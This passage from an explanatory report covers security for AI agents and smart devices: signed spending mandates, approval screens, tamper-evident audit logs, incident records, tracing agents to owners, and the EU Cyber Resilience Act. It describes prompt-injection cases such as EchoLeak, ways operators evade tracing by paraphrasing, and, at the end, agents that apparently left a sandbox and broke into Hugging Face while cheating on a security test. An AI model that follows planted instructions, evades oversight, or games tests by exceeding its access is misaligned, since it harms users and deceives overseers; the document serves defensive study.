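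The prototype still relies on the phone's operating system to display the right text. A service can't detect whether an iPhone's owner has removed Apple's restrictions. On Android, the service can recheck the phone at each approval, but the check may miss an intruder who took control after the phone last started. Google once offered a more secure approval screen, drawn by protected hardware, but withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Countersign also can't yet recover a key from a lost phone.

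These results expose a possible weakness in Ganesan's approval step. If the authenticator on the laptop supplies both the summary and the hash, an intruder who controls it could show the owner a €140 order while the phone signs the hash of a different one. Countersign avoids this by signing the text the phone displays.

### Where the standards stand

A shop can't check every maker's private mandate format, so signed mandates need a common standard. NIST launched a programme for this on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promises support for industry standards and open protocols, along with research on agent security and identity. Any guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

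Its cybersecurity centre had already asked for comments on a more specific plan, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the centre wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, and to make an agent's actions traceable to the person who delegated them. Comments closed on 2 April. The centre has since published a summary of them and now takes feedback continuously, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It hasn't settled on a format for mandates.

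The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has more detailed rules because developers already use it to connect agents to tools. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires servers to publish where an agent's software can obtain a token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The software must also name the server that each token is for, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. This should prevent a malicious server from collecting a token that works on other servers.

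These rules don't amount to a mandate. An earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made authorisation optional and let programs on the owner's own computer take credentials from their environment, a practice the Nx thieves exploited. Ganesan adds that, by default, MCP's tokens still work for anyone who holds them. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that where such standards call for human approval, they don't specify how the approval reaches the service. If it travels through the agent's computer, the agent can fake it.

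Other standards mainly identify the agent. In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, address, skills and login requirements. *AI Identity* also reports that the payments company Block's everyday systems already combine OAuth with standards for identifying programs. That is good evidence that a large company can give its programs verifiable identities, but a shop can know which program is calling without knowing whether the program's owner agreed to spend €200.

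Payment mandates are at an earlier stage. Ganesan reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards, has set up working groups on how agents should authenticate and receive delegated authority in commerce. Until companies agree on a format, an owner has to rely on limits built into particular products, such as Circle's cap.

### A hijacked agent with a valid mandate

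Anyone who hijacks the agent can use its mandate. If an attacker plants a review that leads the agent to buy the worst lamp in the shop for €200, the order passes all five checks. Ganesan accepts that an attacker who plants text can still misuse any service the mandate allows.

A mandate limits the loss if an agent is hijacked, especially when it includes the delivery address. The hijacker then can't have a €200 lamp sent somewhere else, and if the agent buys a lamp the owner dislikes, the owner can return it. The owner still needs checks like CaMeL's to stop the agent from following planted instructions, because the shop can't tell what the agent has read.

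The mandate may also make a dispute harder to win. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, an agent's actions can bind the person it acts for if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. South and colleagues argue that a signed delegation reduces the need to judge by appearances. The delegation helps the owner if the shop ships a €250 lamp, since the shop ignored a limit it could read, but it helps the shop if someone tricked the agent into a €200 order. A law adopted in 49 US states may release one party from an error that the other would have caught by following their agreed security procedure. It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI agents.

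### Approving without reading

If an agent asks its owner before every purchase to guard against hijacking, the owner may start approving by reflex, as Zenity Labs warned. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and questions only for rare or sensitive ones. Deciding which actions are sensitive isn't easy, though. If the agent has to ask about orders above €100, a hijacker can place two orders for €95 without triggering a question. Applying the threshold to the day's total would catch the second order.

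Ganesan limits requests to actions listed in the mandate and shows the owner what each approval covers. He says user studies are needed to find out whether people read what they are shown. Breckenridge and colleagues leave careless approval out of their model, so their proofs guarantee that the agent can't press the button for the owner but not that the owner pays attention.

Stronger proof of approval also shifts some of the risk to the owner. Countersign prevents a person from handing the approval key to an agent and later blaming the agent for what it approved. A company that must have a human approve its payments would want that guarantee. But if a tired customer taps "yes" to a fraudulent order, the shop has a signed record of consent. If the customer's agent had instead approved the order with a code it read from an email, the customer could at least say that nobody had asked them.

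Approval screens should therefore show the few facts that matter, such as the price, the seller and the delivery address, in words that the agent didn't write. Some approval services don't do this. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the published version of a package from World, a company that verifies that users are human, displays a summary written by the agent.

### Who learns what the agent does

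An agent that proves its identity to every service also leaves a record of its owner's activity. South and colleagues warn that the identity provider can see which services the agent visits and combine them into a profile. Records of the agent controlling a lamp reveal little, but the same agent may book a clinic appointment or join a union for its owner, and records of those visits are more sensitive.

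The provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the owner, so that the lamp shop and the clinic can't compare records. The provider still knows that both pseudonyms belong to the same person. The certificates used to authenticate secure chips may also let services recognise the same device. Ganesan's design reports only the strength of the protection, on a scale from 0 to 3, but he says this only partly solves the problem.

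With verifiable credentials, a standard for digital certificates that the owner keeps, the owner could show the shop that a valid mandate exists without disclosing a name or involving the identity provider in each purchase. South and colleagues consider this more private, but say that OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for revocation. A shop that accepts a mandate without contacting anyone also needs another way to find out that the owner has cancelled it.

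*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design without a central provider. Owners and agents create their own identifiers from key pairs, and each agent holds a time-limited permission linked to a responsible person. Such systems usually keep their identifiers and lists of revoked credentials on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. No single company would see all of the agent's logins, but an owner who uses one identifier everywhere could leave a trail that is just as hard to erase.

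## Audit logs that cannot be quietly rewritten

If an agent orders a €200 lamp that its owner didn't want, the signed mandate shows that the agent was allowed to buy it, but not whether the owner asked for that lamp, a planted review steered the agent to it, or the agent misread the request. To find out, someone needs a record made at the time and a reason to believe nobody has changed it since.

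### What a log has to establish

A log should establish who gave a command, what the agent was permitted to do and what it did. For the home robot that opens the front door to a courier at eleven at night, the entries might hold:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who gave the command? | The request, the key that signed it and the random number it answered |
| What had the robot read or heard? | The source and a hash of each message, web page or recording |
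| What was permitted? | The version of the rules in force and the result of the permission check |
| What happened? | The command sent to the lock and the lock's signed reply |

Ordinary logs tend to leave out what the agent had read, which is why they wouldn't have explained the Comet attack.

The agent shouldn't be the only author of this record. It may be mistaken, as Ash was about the email it claimed to have deleted, and a hijacker can make it write false entries or alter old ones. The permission checker and the lock should therefore write their own entries. If the robot's log shows the door opening at 21:00 and the lock's log shows 23:00, the owner at least knows one of them is wrong.

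### Three entries in a chain

A hash chain makes it hard to change an old entry without leaving a trace. It works like the running record that a secure chip keeps during start-up, with log entries in place of programs. Each entry gets a digest, another name for the output of a hash function:

new digest = Hash(previous digest + new entry)

A toy hash shows the effect. Multiply the previous digest by 17, add the entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Each entry is a time at which the door opened, written as a four-digit number, and the chain starts from zero. The first digest is 408, so the second is the remainder of 408 × 17 + 2300, which is 263. Now suppose that someone changes the second entry from 23:00 to 21:00:

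| Door opened | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | 408 | 408 |
| 23:00, altered to 21:00 | 263 | 63 |
| 23:10 | 799 | 390 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its digest is different, so anyone who wrote down 799 can tell that the history has changed. With the toy hash, a cheat could easily invent a false history that also ends in 799, but a real hash function prevents this.

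The chain alone doesn't stop an intruder who controls the whole log, because they can recompute every digest after the altered entry. The new chain, ending in 390, is consistent, so someone else has to hold a copy of the original digest. The lock could send its latest digest to the owner's phone every hour, which takes only 32 bytes with SHA-256. An intruder could then rewrite only the entries made since the last message without detection. Cutting the lock's connection would stop new digests from getting out, but the owner could treat a missing message as a warning.

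### Keys that the machine erases

A delivery robot may be out of contact for hours, which leaves a long stretch of its log unprotected. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a remedy in 1998. The robot starts by sharing a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. Each time it writes an entry, it does three things:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
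2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for the chain's latest digest.
3. It replaces the key with Hash(key) and erases the old one.

If an intruder takes over after entry 50, they can read the key for entry 51 from the robot's memory and compute all later keys from it. A hash can't be run backwards, so they can't recover the key for entry 20, which they would need to give an altered entry 20 a valid tag. The trusted computer kept the first key, so it can compute the whole series and check every tag. The robot also encrypts each entry with a second key derived from that entry's key, so the intruder can't read where the robot went earlier in the day.

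After the takeover, however, the intruder controls what the robot records. The intruder can also delete earlier entries, and the trusted computer will detect the gap only when the robot next makes contact. The intruder can't hide the deletion by cutting the log short, because a complete log needs a closing entry and the robot has already erased the key needed to write a valid one at that point. Schneier and Kelsey say that only hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a printer, can prevent deletion. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

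The trusted computer could forge the whole log, since it knows the first key. That doesn't matter if the owner runs it, but if the robot's maker does, anyone using the log to settle whether the robot was faulty has to trust the maker. Machines with different owners can reduce this problem by recording each other's digests, which Schneier and Kelsey propose as an extension. If the delivery robot and each customer's lock exchanged digests at the door, a company that later rewrote the robot's history would also have to change the logs in its customers' homes to hide the change.

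### Checking one entry in a million

Someone who holds only the latest digest of a chain and wants to check one old entry needs data for everything recorded since. For a busy log that is impractical. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the digests in a tree instead. A log with four records, the size that Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* uses to explain the idea, would look like this:

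```
h1 = Hash(record 1)      h2 = Hash(record 2)
h3 = Hash(record 3)      h4 = Hash(record 4)

left  = Hash(h1 + h2)
right = Hash(h3 + h4)
top   = Hash(left + right)
```

The owner keeps only the top digest. To prove that record 3 is in the log, whoever runs the log supplies the record, h4 and the left digest. The owner computes h3, then the right digest, then the top, and compares the result with the stored copy. The proof takes two digests for four records and one more each time the log doubles, so a log of a million records (slightly less than 2²⁰) takes about twenty.

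Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. A proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a household's devices are likely to need.

A dishonest log keeper could still maintain two logs, showing the owner one in which the door opened at 23:00 and the insurer another in which it stayed shut. Each log would match its own top digest. The tree allows a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, but this exposes the second log only if the owner and the insurer compare digests, or if the keeper has to publish them where both can look. Crosby and Wallach therefore require at least one honest auditor. A keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular digest can tamper with the entries behind it without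 risk of detection.

### Disputes between the parts of a self-driving car

Chains and trees protect an entry after it is written, but the entry may have been false from the start. *ADLP* (Accountable Data Logging Protocol), a 2019 paper by Yoon and Shao at Yale, addresses this problem for machines that run software from several companies.

Suppose a self-driving car runs a stop sign. One supplier wrote the program that handles the camera, and another wrote the program that recognises traffic signs. The camera program logged sending a picture with a stop sign in it, but the recogniser logged receiving a picture without one. One entry is false, and an investigator can't tell which. Either supplier might have designed its program to record false entries to avoid blame. A program could also leave out an exchange, invent one, write an entry under another program's name or give a false time.

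The programs send data directly to each other, so no third program sees what passed between them. A central relay could keep a neutral record, but if it failed, every program would lose its data at once. Yoon and Shao instead make each side collect evidence about the other:

1. The camera program gives the picture a sequence number, signs a hash of the number and the picture, and sends everything to the recogniser.
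2. The recogniser returns a hash of what it received, with its own signature.
3. Both programs log the exchange, and each entry includes both signatures.

To record that it received a different picture, a recogniser would need the camera program's signature on that picture, which it can't forge. If it logs nothing, the camera program's log entry still contains the recogniser's signed receipt. The recogniser can't easily withhold the receipt, because the camera program would then stop sending it pictures. Cutting off the pictures works well for keeping records, but in traffic a recogniser without pictures could be more dangerous than a gap in the log.

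Yoon and Shao prove that the protocol identifies the false or missing entry in any exchange between two programs that aren't colluding. Two programs from the same supplier can hide or invent exchanges between themselves without leaving a trace, but they can't do this with a program from another company. An investigator might therefore see a good picture go into one supplier's group of programs and a wrong steering command come out, which is often enough to decide which company should pay, even without learning which program failed.

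The protocol doesn't check whether a program did its job well. A recogniser that receives a picture of a stop sign and reports a clear road may log its input and output accurately, and the investigator uses those entries to find the fault. A camera program that signs a fabricated picture also passes every check. Unless all the programs involved collude, the times in the log establish the order of events, but not exactly when each one happened.

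The audit log also depends on a trustworthy log server, private keys that stay secret and a valid signature on every message. If a program could attach an invalid signature to a picture, the recipient's log entry would fail the check, and nobody could show who was responsible. In the prototype, the communication software signs messages automatically to prevent this. But that software runs inside each supplier's program, so a supplier who modified it might get around the safeguard.

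Yoon and Shao measured the cost on a car one-tenth of normal size, which drove itself round an indoor track with a camera and a laser scanner. Hashing and signing took about 3 milliseconds for a steering command and 3.5 for a picture. Messages arrived later by roughly twice that time, because the recipient also had to sign. The average processor load was:

| | Processor load |
|---|---|
| No logging | 77.2% |
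| Ordinary logging | 83.2% |
| Logging with the protocol | 88.7% |

The protocol made the log only 1.1% larger than ordinary logging did, because nearly all the space went to pictures of about 900 kilobytes each, to which signatures add little. But for a short steering command, the sender's entry grew from 69 to 359 bytes. The car's one camera produced about 18 megabytes a second, or 65 gigabytes an hour, so storing the data is a bigger problem than making it trustworthy. Yoon and Shao didn't test a full-size car, which has many more sensors.

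A home robot and an electronic lock exchange far fewer messages, and nobody would notice a delay of a few milliseconds before a door opens. The same exchange of signatures would prove that the robot sent the request to open the lock and that the lock received it.

### A flight recorder for robots

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores mechanical facts such as speed and braking. In 2017 the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, which would also record how the robot reached its decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", the software that does the robot's ethical reasoning. Recording the governor's internal states just before an accident would let an investigator find out why the robot chose wrongly.

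The proposal has since become a draft open standard. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot sensed, how it moved and what its control system decided. It is meant for investigating near misses as well as accidents. Yoon and Shao complain that car manufacturers' proprietary recorders make it hard for outside investigators to examine the data independently. A common format would help with this problem.

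An investigator may well find the exact reason for a decision if the governor works through a list of written rules. A robot run by a language model has no such list. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a recorder can store that text. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. The investigator could learn from the recorder that the robot heard the courier, wrote that parcels were welcome and ordered the door open, but would still be partly guessing why it gave the parcel more weight than the ten o'clock rule.

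### Which records to keep after an incident

Ezell and colleagues' main proposal, which concerns software agents, starts from the possible causes of an incident that an investigator needs to tell apart: how a company built the agent, the task and material the agent was given, and mistakes the agent made while working. Most incidents involve more than one of these.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for its user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults could need different fixes, and only Microsoft's internal records could show which one occurred.

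Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep three kinds of record:

- Activity logs hold every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the written reasoning, with times and session numbers.
- System documentation covers the exact version and settings, how the company trained the model, and what it changed in each update. Investigators may also need access to the same version to rerun the incident.
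- Tool records show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, which errors occurred, and how things stood before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

The incident report would be shorter, with private material removed, and investigators could request the rest. Storage periods are a weak point in this plan. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally stored nothing. Thirty days is short for a quiet hijacking, since an agent like the one in the AgentForger attack could read an employee's mail for months before anyone noticed. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that handle money or other sensitive matters.

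Public catalogues can't fill the gap, because they depend on what companies, researchers and journalists disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as the risk of using an agent. Many of the other records are researchers' demonstrations, so the percentage depends heavily on which events the catalogue includes.

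### Tracing an agent to its owner

An investigator can't request an agent's records without knowing whose agent it is. A person harassed by an unknown agent sees its messages but not the account behind it. The company that supplies the language model has logs linked to accounts, but can't tell which of its many sessions sent those messages. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026, the link between the break-in and the agents became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

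Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose tracing an agent to its account by marking what the agent reads. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to the agent. It then asks model suppliers to search their logs for that code around the time the agent read it. A supplier that finds the code can look up the account. The code reaches the model by the same route as a prompt injection, but it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

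Codes work well when the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had put in conversations and test servers' responses. A malicious operator can defeat the search by paraphrasing everything before the model sees it. Against such operators, the researchers use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The investigators secretly pick five from a longer list, and the supplier looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of them. An operator who removes these properties also risks removing information the agent needs.

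| | Marked sessions found | Found after rewriting by an operator who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

So an informed scammer could escape most searches of conversations at this setting. In a separate test with nine properties, though, the search still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also doubled the messages' length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers, which would hamper many scams.

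False matches are a serious problem even at low error rates. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search period, a 1.5% error rate would match about 150 innocent ones. With nine properties and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The result would be poor grounds for closing an account automatically, and Chocron and colleagues treat it as a ranked list for people to review.

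The tests were also somewhat artificial. A language model generated the conversations, the hacking exercises used only fifteen custom-made challenges, and the marked web pages were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method can't trace an agent if its operator runs the model on private hardware, if the supplier keeps no logs, or if the agent has stopped reading messages by the time the investigation begins.

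Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to a victim. If the owner's assistant was hijacked, the owner would need a log of what the assistant had read to show where its instructions came from.

### Who reads the log, and who shouldn't

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself. A log may deter a supplier or an employee who expects someone to check it, but it is unlikely to deter a thief who uses a stolen password from abroad, or to change the behavior of an agent that misunderstands its instructions.

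Few owners will read thousands of entries about doors and vacuuming, but a program can alert them to the few that matter, such as a door opening after ten or a new key on the robot's list. The lock marks certain entries as important when it writes them, and Crosby and Wallach's tree carries the marks up into its digests. The owner can then request every marked entry from the past month with a proof that the list is complete, so a company that runs the log can't leave out an embarrassing one. This works only if the lock marks entries correctly.

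A complete log is also a detailed account of someone's private life. A personal agent's log holds its owner's messages, purchases and reading, and a home robot's log may also include pictures of every room. Investigators want as much of this information as possible, but a burglar or a controlling partner could use it too. Ezell and colleagues note that privacy rules and uncertainty about legal liability discourage companies from keeping or sharing such records, but European law requires some AI providers to report serious incidents.

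Careful design can limit the exposure. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, each entry's encryption key depends on its type, so an investigator can receive the keys to the lock's entries but not the camera's. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the log keeper delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

Deleting an entry and keeping only its digest can still reveal what the entry said. If the entry contains just the time a door opened, to the minute, there are only 1,440 possibilities in a day, and anyone with the digest can hash them all and see which one matches. The lock should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erase that number along with the entry. The remaining digest can still be used to verify the rest of the tree, but no longer reveals when the door opened.

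## What European law requires of connected products

Few buyers can tell whether a smart lock protects its log or whether a robot's server verifies who owns the robot, so makers often have little reason to pay for either safeguard. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes such safeguards a condition of sale in the EU. It applies to hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, from robot vacuums to password managers.

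### The safeguards in Annex I

The act's first annex contains requirements for most of the safeguards an owner relies on:

| Safeguard | Wording in Annex I |
|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | "protection from unauthorised access by appropriate control mechanisms" |
| Encryption | "protect the confidentiality of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data" |
| Integrity of commands and software | protection "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user" |
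| Logging | "recording and monitoring relevant internal activity" |
| Security updates | automatic by default, "with a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" |

The manufacturer applies these requirements based on its own risk assessment. If it decides that one doesn't apply to its product, it has to justify this in the technical documentation.

The annex doesn't mention tamper resistance. The closest provision is the integrity requirement, which protects programs and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised. An owner who installs different software has authorised the change, so this wording gives a manufacturer no obvious reason to prevent it, though it doesn't require the manufacturer to allow it.

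The logging requirement is the weakest of the five. The annex sets no storage period and doesn't mention hash chains or any other way to detect that a log has been altered, although the general duty to protect stored data should cover log entries. The annex also lets users turn logging off, so an intruder or a misled agent that can change the owner's settings may be able to do the same.

Makers must provide updates that fix security holes for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These fixes are normally free, and where possible the maker must deliver them separately from new features, so that an owner can accept one without the other. If the maker goes out of business, it only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

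### Who must comply, and from when

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under their own name. Chinese companies such as DJI and Unitree must comply for anything they sell in the EU, and importers must check that the manufacturer has done the required assessment. Someone who substantially modifies a robot takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified part if they then sell the robot, but not if they keep it.

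The act excludes cars, aircraft and medical devices that have their own EU rules, as well as products developed exclusively for defence.

One set of duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

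The 24-hour reporting period starts once an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain that a vulnerability is being exploited. ENISA's reporting website opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware of the exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the act. Manufacturers therefore need their own audit logs to prove they reported on time.

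The reporting duty covers products already in people's homes, and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that it continues after the maker stops supporting them. The other manufacturer duties, including everything in Annex I, start on 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt from the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. EU product law applies the date to each unit, so a robot first placed on the market in 2028 has to comply even if its model is older.

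### Proving that a product complies

A manufacturer shows compliance by assessing the product, writing up the evidence, signing a declaration and adding the CE mark. Who does the assessment depends on the product's core function:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, probably including robot vacuums | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Smart locks, browsers, password managers, general-purpose home assistants | The manufacturer if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme, otherwise an outside body |
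| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

The law firm CMS explains that secondary functions don't change a product's category. A smart lock may therefore face a stricter assessment than a home robot that sends it the command to open.

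Annex I sets out required results and leaves the technical detail to standards. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has recognised for this act, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. As of 27 July 2026 the EU had recognised none. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* reports that European standards bodies are working on about 41, with deadlines of 31 October 2026 for the two core standards and 30 October 2027 for the last group, six weeks before the requirements apply. If the standard for smart locks is late, lock makers will need outside assessments, and Addleshaw Goddard warns that the assessment bodies have limited capacity.

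Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Annex I requirements or the reporting rules. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit would be €50 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market or recall it, which may worry a company that relies on one popular robot more than the fine would.

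### Does the act cover a personal agent?

Whether the act covers an agent depends largely on where the agent's software runs. The European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance, the act covers software that runs on the user's own device, including browser extensions, but not software that the user only reaches through a web browser. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

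On this reading, the act covers 1Password's extension and Perplexity's Comet, a browser that people install. It probably doesn't cover the web page in the AgentForger attack, where a link made OpenAI's service build an agent in an employee's name.

A cloud service can still come under the act as part of another product. This "remote data processing" has to meet three conditions:

- The processing happens at a distance.
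- Without it, the product couldn't perform one of its functions.
- The product's manufacturer developed the software, or someone developed it under the manufacturer's responsibility.

When a company sells a phone app for an agent that runs on the company's servers, the act covers the servers as well as the app, because the app can't work without them. The same agent may fall outside the act if a customer uses it only through a browser, although it can do just as much damage. If a small firm's app relies on another company's language model, the act covers the app but probably not the model. A separate EU directive sets security rules for cloud companies of medium size and above.

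*Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said manufacturers didn't know how far the act reached into the cloud. The Commission's guidance addresses this with worked examples, including a smart thermostat and an industrial robot. None of the examples that cyberresilienceact.eu lists is a language-model agent.

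Annex I requires makers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and security specialists know that language models are open to prompt injection, meaning they can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. The annex also requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, so the more plausible reading is that makers have to limit what a misled agent can do, as Perplexity did when it blocked Comet from opening local files. A stricter reading could keep every agent that reads email off the market. Until a court or a standard settles which reading is right, makers have to judge for themselves how much protection is enough.

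### The Romo and Unitree flaws under the act

DJI's servers accepted one customer's token for other people's vacuums, which would breach Annex I's requirement on unauthorised access. Sending that customer strangers' floor plans would also breach the confidentiality requirement. DJI's encryption of the traffic would not be a defence, because the annex treats encryption as one means of keeping data confidential. The fault was in the servers, not the vacuums, but the act's introduction specifically includes cloud functions that let users control a maker's smart home devices remotely.

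Unitree's shared key is a less straightforward case, because the annex doesn't explicitly require a separate key for each device. An authority would have to argue that a control mechanism anyone can bypass with a published key isn't "appropriate". That argument looks strong. The annex also requires a design that reduces the impact of an incident, whereas Unitree's let one hijacked robot take over others nearby. Still, if a standard required a separate key for each device, makers would know what to do before anyone published their keys.

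If the reporting rules had applied at the time, the manufacturers wouldn't necessarily have had to report either flaw as an exploited vulnerability. That category requires a malicious actor, and Azdoufal wasn't one. His access to strangers' data might have counted as a severe incident, which doesn't depend on motive. Makris and Finisterre's work on Unitree's robots probably wouldn't have fit either category without evidence of an attack on someone else's robot.

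The act also might not have prevented the Romo flaw. DJI could probably have assessed the vacuum itself, and the outside certifications it obtained don't seem to have exposed the problem. The act requires "effective and regular tests", which ought to cover the ownership check. A maker that skips that test may not be caught until a researcher finds the flaw, but it would then face a fine.

### Rules for AI systems and radio equipment

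The EU's AI Act has stricter logging rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 makes providers keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data. A high-risk product satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires.

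An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, 2 August 2028. Most robot vacuums and shopping agents probably aren't high-risk, so their owners can't count on six months of logs.

Since 1 August 2025, an older EU regulation has required internet-connected devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio to avoid harming networks. Devices that handle personal data must also protect it, and those that transfer money must guard against fraud. These rules probably covered Romos and Unitree robots that entered the EU market after that date. But the rules concern the equipment itself, so they apply more clearly to Unitree's Bluetooth flaw than to a missing check on DJI's servers.

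In 2024, the United Kingdom took the narrower approach of banning default passwords shared by every unit and requiring makers to publish a security contact and state how long they would provide updates. The password ban probably wouldn't cover Unitree's built-in encryption keys or DJI's missing ownership check.

### Volunteers and small makers

Many commercial products contain free code that volunteers wrote, and open-source developers feared that the act would make them responsible for it. In 2023, when the act was still a draft, the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, warned that the act could make it liable for products it had earned nothing from.

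The legislators responded by limiting the act to commercial supply. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it, and a project can accept donations and stay exempt if it doesn't intend to make a profit. Charging for the software, or using it to sell other services, can bring it under the act. An agent like OpenClaw could therefore be exempt when volunteers give it away but covered when a company sells a version of it.

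The final text also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that provide lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine them. They also have some reporting duties, which appear to start only in December 2027. Most of the work falls to the companies that put free code in their products. They must check the code, report any flaws to its maintainers and share the fixes they write. This seems fair, since those companies earn the money, but a volunteer may still receive many reports with no one paid to deal with them.

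Small manufacturers received less relief. Work by ENISA, cited by cyberresilienceact.eu, suggests that more small firms know about the act than can comply with it. The Commission's guidance contains 67 practical examples aimed mainly at small firms, and the act provides for lower assessment fees and a reporting helpdesk. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the guidance would help firms avoid "unnecessary burden and legal uncertainty", according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU guides firms on cyber-resilience law* (2026).

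Small and micro-sized firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but they must meet the same security requirements as DJI. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could in theory be fined €15 million, although authorities must take its size into account. Exempting small firms from the security requirements would have been hard to justify to their customers, because a stranger can spy through a start-up's robot as easily as through a large company's.

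## Agents that overstepped with no hijacker

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies only if a malicious actor is involved, but a break-in can happen without one. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. No outsider was directing the agents, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the site. The agents were taking a security test and looking for a way to cheat on it.

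### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told that any other method would fail. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

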